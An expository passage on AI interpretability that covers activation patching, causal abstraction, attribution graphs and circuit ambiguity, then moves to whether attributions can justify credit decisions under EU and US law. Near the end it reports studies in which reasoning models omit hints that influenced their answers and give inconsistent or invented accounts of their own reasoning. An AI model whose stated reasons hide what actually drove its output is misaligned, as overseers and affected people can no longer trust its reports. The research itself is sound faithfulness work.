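They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations. A description of the nested program is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the two-route program. A list of input scores has no intermediate steps to match, so it fails the causal-mechanistic condition.

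A complete printout of a network's multiplications wouldn't help anyone much. As a Stanford AI Lab blog post points out, we can already trace a network's arithmetic, but that doesn't tell us whether the network is safe to deploy or treats groups fairly. An explanation has to group the arithmetic into larger steps that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, and that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need more detail than a tool for monitoring one.

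### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching tests whether an internal part of a model affects the output by replacing that part's activation with its activation on a different input. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" and continues with "John". The researcher also runs the model with the names swapped. She then repeats the original run, but gives one attention head, a component that moves information between words, its activation from the swapped run. If the output shifts from "John" towards "Mary", that head affects the model's choice of name on this prompt.

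Researchers use such tests to search for circuits, which *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes as minimal subnetworks that implement particular behaviours. The result depends on the direction of the patch. "Noising" starts from a run that shows the behaviour and damages one part, while "denoising" starts from a run that lacks it and restores one part.

In the nested program, approval needs both a high income and a favourable answer about debt or history. Damaging either one leads to rejection, so noising finds both. If an applicant lacks both, restoring only one doesn't lead to approval, so denoising finds neither. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes this pattern in circuits that work like an AND.

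The two-route program shows the opposite pattern for an applicant with both routes open. Closing either route alone still leaves the applicant approved, so noising misses both routes. Denoising finds both, because opening either one in a rejected applicant's run is enough for approval. Joshi and colleagues endorse earlier advice to test in both directions, since a part can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary.

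### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Patching shows that a part of a network matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what the parts compute. The researcher writes a simple program that might describe the network, matches each variable in the program to some part of the network, and checks whether the same intervention has the same effect on both.

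The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, and that a hidden unit called L3 holds the intermediate sum. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5, for which the intermediate sum should be 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, for which the intermediate sum should be 9, and record the activation of L3.
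3. Repeat the run on 1, 3 and 5, but with the recorded activation in place of L3's own.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs 9 + 5 = 14. If L3 instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the recorded value is 11 and the network outputs 1 + 11 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the predicted output. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly on this measure if it reaches its answers in a different way from the one hypothesized.

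The same test distinguishes the lender's two programs. Applicants P and Q both have a short history, but P has a high income and high debt, while Q has a low income and low debt. Both programs reject both applicants.

| Program | Intermediate values for P | Intermediate values for Q | Decision for P with Q's intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | debt or history favourable: 0 | debt or history favourable: 1 | approve |
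| Two-route | both routes closed | both routes closed | reject |

The nested program approves the hybrid because it combines P's high income with Q's favourable answer about debt. The two-route program has already combined Q's debt with her low income, so neither of her routes leads to approval.

The post treats LIME and similar methods as a special case of causal abstraction in which the simple program has only two variables, the input and the output. According to the post, attribution can also help match variables to a network's internal parts. A large network has an enormous number of possible matches, and attribution scores can suggest which parts to try first.

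### Scores for internal parts

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal parts. The Shapley value works with any set of players, so we can use neurons or attention heads instead of inputs. The scores then depend on how the network is built. In the nested program, removing the answer about debt or history takes away the approved applicant's whole approval. In the two-route program, each route scores 1/2 when both are open and the baseline has both closed.

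But the routes would also score 1/2 each if the program required both, just as the decision rules "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*" had the same scores. Scoring parts inside the network helps to find the ones that matter, but the scores still don't show how those parts combine.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part, which is slow for a model with millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the gradient. If a part has activation *a* in the original run and *a′* in the other run, and *m* is the output of interest, then

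$$\text{effect of the patch}\approx(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every part. Like a saliency map, the estimate can miss an effect where the function is flat. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

### How attribution graphs work

Attribution graphs go further by scoring the connections between internal parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied to its language models. These models alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. Single neurons in the MLPs often respond to many unrelated things, so the method replaces them with parts that are easier to label:

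1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For one prompt, put the learned features in place of the MLPs. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference from the original model, and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later one.
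4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.

With the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, the input to each learned feature *t* is a simple sum:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activation of an earlier node *s*, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the strength of its connection to *t*. Each term is an attribution score, and together the terms account for all of the feature's input, much as attributions that satisfy completeness account for a model's output.

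*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The word "Dallas" could get a high input score in either case. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", as well as a more direct path.

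To test the path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This test is much like an interchange intervention and is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state.

In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. An input attribution could have credited the rhyme in the first line, but it could not have shown when the model selected a word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

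### Coverage and error of the graphs

The error nodes and fixed attention patterns make the replacement's output match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Other tests in the two papers are more informative.

| Test | Result reported in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Replacement without error nodes predicts the same next token as an 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
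| Error in reproducing MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between predicted and actual effects, one layer after a change (1 is perfect) | about 0.8 |
| Prompts for which the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight | about a quarter |

The 50% comes from fairly hard prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The similarity of 0.8 applies only to the next layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that errors grow considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph that describes short paths fairly well can therefore describe long ones poorly.

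The predictions came close in an arithmetic example. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing features for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

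Holding attention fixed also leaves out a large part of some computations. Ameisen and colleagues use a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to write "Sally" again, but not that the model looked back to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and leaves out how the model picked 1945. Error nodes can also hide the computation. In a disguised request for malware, they covered almost all of the relevant words, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

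The connections also don't show by themselves how a feature combines its inputs. Suppose two connections each add 1 to a feature's input. If the feature becomes active above 0.5, either connection is enough, but if it becomes active only above 1.5, it needs both. When both connections are active, the graph has the same scores in either case. To tell the cases apart, a reader has to look up the threshold in the replacement model or remove one connection at a time.

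In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for making such graphs for models with public weights. According to the announcement, the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### What the methods estimate and what people claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about these methods comes from not stating what quantity each method estimates. They compare what each method can establish with the stronger conclusions people draw from it.

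| Method | What it estimates | Stronger conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | how sensitive one output is to its inputs, or an input's contribution relative to a baseline | these inputs were responsible for the output |
| Sparse autoencoders | a set of features, few active at a time, from which the network's activations can be rebuilt | these are the concepts the network uses |
| Circuit discovery | the effect of a chosen kind of damage on the tested prompts | this is the mechanism for the behaviour |

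Sparse autoencoders are similar to the transcoders behind attribution graphs, but they rebuild a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation. Different sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well. One set might have separate features for speech and music, while another mixes the two. Joshi and colleagues report from earlier work that automatic tests of labels can give high scores even to features from a network with random weights, so convincing labels don't show which set is right.

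They use Pearl's three levels of causal question to grade the evidence. Like Sarpong and Commey, they class feature attribution as associational, because it involves no intervention on the process that generated the data. But they also class changing a prompt as an intervention, and interventional Shapley values come from similar changes to a model's inputs.

They also hold that patching alone can't establish what would have happened in one particular run, because that requires a causal model of everything that stays the same. But a network without randomness is itself such a model, so one patched run on the same input gives the answer. Their warning about uniqueness is more convincing. A patch that changes the output doesn't rule out that patching other parts would have had the same effect.

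Joshi and colleagues also took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the level of each claim with the level of its evidence. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Typically, a paper said "encodes" when it had only shown that the information could be extracted, or "the circuit" when it had found one circuit among possibly several. Excluding cases that rested only on such conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47%.

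Language models did the grading, with people checking part of it, and they agreed only moderately with one another. The grading also ignored most of the caveats that papers gave elsewhere. The result describes how papers are worded, and Joshi and colleagues say it doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence pick out a single explanation. The researchers trained networks on Boolean functions, which are rules like the lender's, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several kinds of ambiguity:

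- Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without any errors.
- A single circuit had more than one valid interpretation.
- Different algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
- A single algorithm matched different parts of the network equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has one ideal explanation, which its internal structure determines. This could be true even if the usual tests fail to identify that explanation, but researchers would then need better tests to find it.

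Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For an applicant with both routes open, each route in the two-route program is a circuit that produces the approval by itself. Both circuits are real, and the correct explanation is that either is enough. Language models can have similar backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways generated the answer in parallel.

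Ambiguity is a more serious problem when it comes from the researcher's choices. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits in real language models were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The paper also compared two ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons. The choice of baseline therefore affects results inside the network as well as the scores of input features.

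*Certified Circuits* cites evidence that the circuits EAP-IG finds also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and it proposes a method with stability guarantees. Stability would make findings easier to reproduce, but a stable method can still repeat the same mistake.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and traced their effects through to a statement for a regulator. It reports that the resulting circuits differed and were not functionally interchangeable, so a company could give a regulator different accounts of the same model by making different reasonable choices.

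### When a graph of scores describes a mechanism

A graph of scores becomes evidence of a mechanism when it correctly predicts what happens inside the original model after someone changes part of that model. The prediction should cover later parts of the model as well as the output, and the size of each effect as well as its direction. Researchers also need to make the prediction before they measure the effects. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them, which makes the switch in the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento more convincing evidence.

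Some of Ameisen and colleagues' other checks are weaker. Their procedure holds earlier layers at chosen values during a change, so some direct effects in those layers agree with the graph automatically. For this reason, they regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also usually tried changes at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes agreement easier to find.

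A good test must also include cases in which rival explanations predict different results. If the engineer swapped intermediate values only between applicants with high incomes, the nested and two-route programs would give the same decision every time, so she could run thousands of these tests without learning which program the lender uses. She could find out with one swap involving a low-income applicant such as Q. Similarly, to find out whether a feature with two incoming connections needs one or both, she would have to remove each connection separately.

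The remaining doubt is whether the labelled parts exist in the original model or only in its replacement. Researchers could investigate this with networks whose steps they already know. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a way of training a network so that chosen internal units act as the variables in a given program. One team could train some networks to follow the nested program and others the two-route program, and a second team could build attribution graphs without being told which was which. If the second team identified the right program from the graphs well over half the time, that would be direct evidence that the graphs can recover a mechanism that input scores cannot.

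## Whether attributions can justify a decision

Even an engineer who knows every step of the lender's program can't tell from those steps whether the lender should have rejected the applicant. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. The two coincide if a lender refuses a loan because the applicant couldn't repay it. But sometimes the actual reasons aren't good ones, or a good reason for the decision played no part in making it.

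Freiesleben and König think that researchers often confuse justifying a prediction with explaining how the model made it. A heatmap that highlights the parts of a picture that people would look at may persuade them that the model is sound, whether or not the model used those parts. Freiesleben and König also mention "explainers" that receive one prediction and have no other access to the model. Such a program could produce good reasons for the prediction, but it couldn't determine how the model made it.

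### Two lenders with the same scores

Suppose a second lender uses the same rule as the first, but with religion in place of income. It approves members of the majority religion who have low debt or a long credit history, and rejects everyone else. We compute Shapley values for one rejection by each lender against a uniform baseline, as before.

| First lender's applicant | Second lender's applicant | Score at both lenders |
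|---|---|---|
| low income | minority religion | −10/24 |
| high debt | high debt | −1/24 |
| long history | long history | +2/24 |

The numbers are identical because the two rules have the same form. Other methods have the same limitation. The counterfactual explanations are that one applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, and the other with a different religion. The abductive explanations are "if income is low, reject" and "if religion is minority, reject". Even complete descriptions of the two programs would differ only in the name of one field.

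We judge the lenders differently because we know what the names mean and think a lender may consider income but not religion. That view is about how lenders should behave, not about either program. The comparison also doesn't show that the first lender is justified. If most people with low incomes would repay, refusing all of them may be unfair as well as bad business.

### The premises an attribution can supply

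An objection to the second lender's decision could run as follows:

1. The lender's model relied on the applicant's religion when it rejected her.
2. Lenders must not rely on religion in credit decisions.
3. This was a credit decision, and no exception applies to it.
4. The lender therefore acted wrongly.

An attribution can support the first premise. A non-zero interventional Shapley value for religion shows that the program uses that field, which the applicant could hardly have learned from her rejection letter. An attribution can also support the objection that a model relied on something irrelevant, as LIME did when it showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

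The amount of evidence the first premise needs depends on the second. Suppose another member of the minority religion applies to the second lender with high debt and a short credit history. Her scores are −5/24 for religion and −2/24 each for debt and history. Religion has the largest score, but the lender would have rejected her whatever her religion, because her debt and history are both unfavourable. She has a complaint if the law forbids lenders to consider religion at all, but not if it protects only people who would otherwise have got the loan. The first applicant has a complaint under either rule, since changing her religion alone would have reversed the decision.

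The purpose of using a feature can matter too. Clark and colleagues described a model that uses race only to remove race's influence. Some people would forbid such a model, while others would require it. The attribution score for race is compatible with both positions.

Attributions are more useful for objecting to a decision than for defending it, because one forbidden feature may be enough to condemn a decision, while a list of permitted features doesn't show that it was right. A third lender might use postcodes instead of religion, in a city where most members of the minority live in the same few districts. The postcode would appear in the attribution, but anyone objecting would still have to find out who lives where and show that the ban on using religion also covers close substitutes.

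A feature that is useless for recourse can still support an objection. Freiesleben and König give the example of age, which an applicant can't change but which may give her good grounds to contest the decision.

### Norms and the choices made before the model runs

Defending the first lender takes more premises than objecting to the second. The first lender has to show that low income is an acceptable reason for refusal, that the income on the form is correct, that the rule suits this applicant's circumstances, and that the lender is allowed to use a model for such decisions at all.

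Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, looks for these premises in the way people build a model. In her example, a company uses a neural network to select job candidates, and it rejects a competent applicant called Nora. Kasirzadeh divides the question of why it did so into five:

- Which of her features caused the rejection?
- Which of her features were correlated with it?
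- Which statistical assumptions and which objective, chosen for training, contributed to it?
- What part did the particular training data play?
- Which of her characteristics did the designers turn into numbers?

Most explanation methods address the first two questions. The other three concern choices that the designers made before Nora applied. For example, a company that finds staff turnover expensive might define a good employee as one who stays a long time. If Nora has had several short jobs, they will count against her. An attribution could report this correctly without showing whether length of stay was the right thing to predict. A model trained to predict the quality of people's work might have recommended her.

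We could test the effect of such choices by retraining the model with a different target or different data and comparing the results for Nora. That would show whether a choice made a difference, but not whether the company chose well. Kasirzadeh therefore pairs each kind of explanation with the assumptions people need to accept it. To accept an explanation in terms of measured features, they have to agree that those features adequately describe Nora. An institution that considers dignity relevant to hiring but impossible to represent with a number will reject the explanation even if every statement in it is true.

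Kasirzadeh gives a Rhode Island court case as an example of a decision that is hard to measure in this way. In 2019, a 96-year-old man appeared before a judge for speeding in a school zone. He explained that he had been driving his disabled son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the ticket. Kasirzadeh doubts that designers could turn the judge's reasons into inputs for a neural network. They could add an input for medical journeys, but only if they thought of it in advance.

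Another of her questions is why statistics about other people should decide Nora's case. A model may be right about 90% of applicants with short previous jobs, and Nora may be one of the other 10%. Kasirzadeh accepts that we rely on such inferences all the time, but argues that using them for a particular decision needs a defence. Reviewing procedures and oversight, which Yao calls role-explanation, is part of that defence. An attribution can't replace it, because every score presupposes the use of the model.

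### The argument for justifiable AI

If attributions leave out so much of what a justification needs, the law could require a justification directly. Górski (2026) makes this argument about credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a result, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. He places technical explanations in the context of discovery and thinks consumers need a justification.

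Górski's main analogy is with courts. We expect a judge to state the facts, cite the relevant law and connect the two by argument, and we don't ask which neurons fired while the judge was deciding. A judge who consults an expert can't simply report that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should have a similar duty. He also cites studies in which lawyers saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools and didn't know how to interpret it, because they were used to working with facts and arguments.

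Freiesleben and König anticipate part of this argument. They agree that people often justify their actions without giving, or even knowing, their actual reasons, but they deny that machines should be held to the same standard. On their view, explanations of a model should be faithful to the causal process that produced the decision, and a justification that ignores this process is a rationalisation, however good its reasons.

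The court analogy can also support their side. If a judge takes a bribe and then writes a well-argued judgment, the losing party has grounds to challenge it, even if an honest judge could have reached the same result. We accept written reasons without examining the judge's brain partly because we assume those reasons contributed to the decision.

The bribed judge lacks what philosophers call a fitting response to the situation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes this from a right action. Someone who gives money to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not.

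Suppose both lenders reject a member of the minority religion who has a low income and could not repay. The second lender could defend this rejection by pointing to her income, and everything in its letter would be true. But it will also reject a member of that religion who has a high income. To predict how it will treat other people, we need its actual reasons rather than the ones in its letter.

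This reply is weaker against Górski's full position than his title suggests. He wants the right to explanation to cover both a technical explanation and a legal justification, and he objects to companies that supply only the first. The two sides could therefore agree that the stated reasons must be good and that the decision must actually have depended on them.

### What the law requires lenders to explain

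The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) insisted on the second part in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the company had reached her score, it told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the company had assessed her as not creditworthy.

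The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person who has been assessed to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the actual result differed from the result the company described, the company must also explain the difference. A plausible account of how the assessment could have worked is therefore not enough.

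An expert in Vienna had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would by itself be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much changes in her data would have changed the result. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

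According to the judgment, the purpose of the explanation is to enable people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. The explanation is therefore meant to help people argue about whether the decision was justified. The judgment doesn't require the company to prove in the explanation that the decision was right.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

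Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the EU AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone three sections on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For systems that assess creditworthiness, those sections apply only from 2 December 2027, so lawyers could disagree about whether anyone can use Article 86 against a lender before then.

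Górski thinks that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. He finds that right in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. However, other law displaces Article 86 only "to the extent" that it provides the right, so Article 86 may still apply to loans that the directive doesn't cover, or to information that the directive doesn't require.

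American law requires something closer to an attribution. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give factors it actually considered, but it doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

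The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two ways for a lender to pick the reasons from a points-based scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two baselines can lead to different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
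|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Compared with all applicants, a rejected applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 on debt, so income is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with those who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 20 on debt, so the main reason is debt. When a model simply adds up points, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values with their signs reversed.

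We can now sort the legal demands by the questions they raise.

| Legal demand | Question it asks | Can an attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure and principles actually applied | what the model responds to and, in outline, how it computes the result | partly |
| GDPR: effect of changes in the data (suggested by the CJEU) | what would have changed the output | not reliably, but running the model again can |
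| AI Act: role of the system in the procedure | how people and software together reached the decision | no |
| AI Act: main elements of the decision | what the decision depended on | partly |
| Consumer Credit Directive: logic, risks and effects of the processing | what the model responds to, and what the lender did with its output | partly |
| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | what counted most against the applicant | yes, for a stated baseline |

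None of these demands is explicitly for a justification, but some official guidance comes closer. Górski quotes European guidelines on automated decisions under which a company should explain why it considers its categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. He also reports that the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification of automated decisions. Anti-discrimination laws can also force a lender to defend its criteria, and an attribution may then serve as evidence for either side.

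### Arguments, precedents and records

Researchers have developed methods that represent a justification directly. An argumentation framework, in the form that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. The cautious way to evaluate it is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument whose attackers are all under attack from arguments already accepted, and so on until nothing changes. In symbols, we start with the empty set and repeatedly apply

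$$F(S)=\{a : \text{every attacker of } a \text{ is attacked by some member of } S\}$$

Suppose the lender and the rejected applicant exchange these arguments:

- A: The loan should be refused because her income is low.
- B: The income on the form is a typing error, as her payslip shows. (B attacks A.)
- C: The payslip is from a job that she has left. (C attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so we accept it in the first round. In the second round we accept A, because C attacks A's only attacker, B, and so the refusal stands. If her employer confirms that she still works there, this new argument defeats C, which restores B and defeats A.

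Arguments about norms fit the same scheme. The applicant might argue that it is unfair to refuse everyone with a low income, while the lender replies that she has no right to set its lending policy. If each of these arguments attacks the other and nobody adds another argument, the procedure accepts neither and leaves the dispute open. This result is more informative than a score because it shows where the two sides disagree. But somebody has to supply the arguments, and the procedure accepts a false argument if nobody attacks it.

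Lawyers and doctors also justify decisions by comparing cases. In the simplest version, a past decision supports the same decision in any new case where every factor favors it at least as strongly. If the lender once rejected someone with a low income, low debt and a long history, then consistency requires it to reject our applicant, who has a low income, high debt and a long history. This method requires agreement about whether each factor counts for or against the applicant, and it repeats any mistake in the earlier decision. For example, the second lender could cite hundreds of consistent precedents for rejecting members of the minority religion.

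*The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) discusses CheXplain, a system for reading chest X-rays. Its designers distinguish explanations, which describe how the software processes the image, from justifications, which draw on outside information. Doctors who tested the system often wanted justifications, such as the patient's history, how common a diagnosis is, and similar images with a different diagnosis. CheXplain marks the areas that the software used, as an attribution would, but it also shows normal and abnormal X-rays for comparison, so a doctor can check whether the software labels a finding "definite" when she would.

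People need a record that the designers made at the time to learn why a company built its model as it did, because neither arguments nor precedents show this. Model cards, a common format since 2019, state what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups. To answer Kasirzadeh's questions, a record would also have to include the company's reasons for choosing its target, training data and measured features, and the alternatives it rejected. Such a record can be incomplete or self-serving, but a regulator can compare it with the data and the code. It justifies a policy but doesn't show whether the policy suits a particular applicant.

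These methods differ in how the justification relates to the actual reasons for the decision. If the lender decides by evaluating arguments or comparing precedents, the justification and the explanation are the same. If a neural network makes the decision and another program then searches for supporting arguments or cases, the result may be a rationalisation.

### Written rationales and actual reasons

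The same risk arises with justifications written by language models. Górski suggests having a language model write the justification from the facts of a credit case and the output of technical explanation methods. Because these models can invent facts, he would add a layer of logical rules about common credit cases. The technical output would give the text some connection to what the scoring model did, but only as far as that output is faithful.

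When a language model makes the decision itself, researchers can test whether its stated reasons match what it relied on. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a test. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detailed reasoning is not evidence that a model has stated its real reasons.

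In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues used a different test and found much lower rates. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and the same question with the two things swapped. Some models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically for 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

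A model can be perfectly consistent while leaving out a reason that influenced it, so the first figure still matters despite the second. The test with hints is closer to the risk a lender faces, because a hidden influence such as religion could push every decision in the same direction. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so a lender would have to measure the rate for the model it uses.

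A model may also lack access to its own workings. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, rather than the separate paths in its attribution graph. The school method justifies the answer of 95, but the model did not use that method to find it.

A regulator could test a lender's letters the way researchers test rationales, by changing the entry that a letter cites and running the decision again. The regulator would also have to look for reasons that the letter leaves out. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a high income and belong to the majority religion, and it rejects a woman who meets neither condition. Its letter mentions only her income. Changing just her income or just her religion wouldn't get her the loan, so the regulator would discover the lender's use of religion only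 by changing it on a form that already shows a high income.

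## What people learn from attributions and from other explanations

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief. A loan applicant may learn from an attribution that her low income counted most against her. She may then conclude that the lender ignored the rest of her form, or that it considers people with low incomes unlikely to repay, but the attribution supports neither conclusion.

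### Highlighted words as an agent's reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people understand explanations of a model much as they understand explanations of a person's behaviour. People look for the events that led to the behaviour (causal attribution), but they also ascribe intentions to whoever behaved that way (social attribution). In a 1944 experiment, people ascribed emotions and goals even to simple moving shapes. If a translation program keeps using masculine grammar for "doctor", its users may say it believes all doctors are men.

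Jacovi and Goldberg study a type of text classifier made of two networks, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. A reader may take them as a summary made before the decision and containing everything needed for it, or as evidence picked out afterwards to support it. The design doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector processes the whole text and can learn during training to determine the class itself.

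One invented example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed" is. Suppose also that the selector has learned to highlight the words that people would, and that people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector then highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Readers will infer that "disappointed" misled the model, and anyone who disputes the classification will argue about that word, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the result.

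Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights can carry hidden signals by training another network to guess the classifier's label from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews with two possible labels, the network was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions.

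Their remedy is to classify the full text first, then select words and check that the predictor gives the same label for those words alone. Readers can then safely treat the highlighted words as evidence, but not as a summary. They can't treat a SHAP heatmap of a text as a summary either, because words with low scores may also have contributed to the output.

### What readers fill in

A reader can also misunderstand the role a highlighted word played in the model's output. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023) analyse this mistake using four concepts that, according to psychologists, people use to explain behaviour. They illustrate the concepts with a self-driving car whose dirty camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50. The car goes too fast, hits a bump and crashes into a wall.

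| Concept | In the crash | Does a feature attribution provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation cause: what shaped the actor's picture of the world | the sign and the dirt on the camera | yes |
| Internal representation: that picture itself | "the limit is 50" | no |
| External cause: what affected the outcome without affecting the picture | the bump | no |
| Contrast case: a situation in which things would have gone differently | a clean camera | only sometimes |

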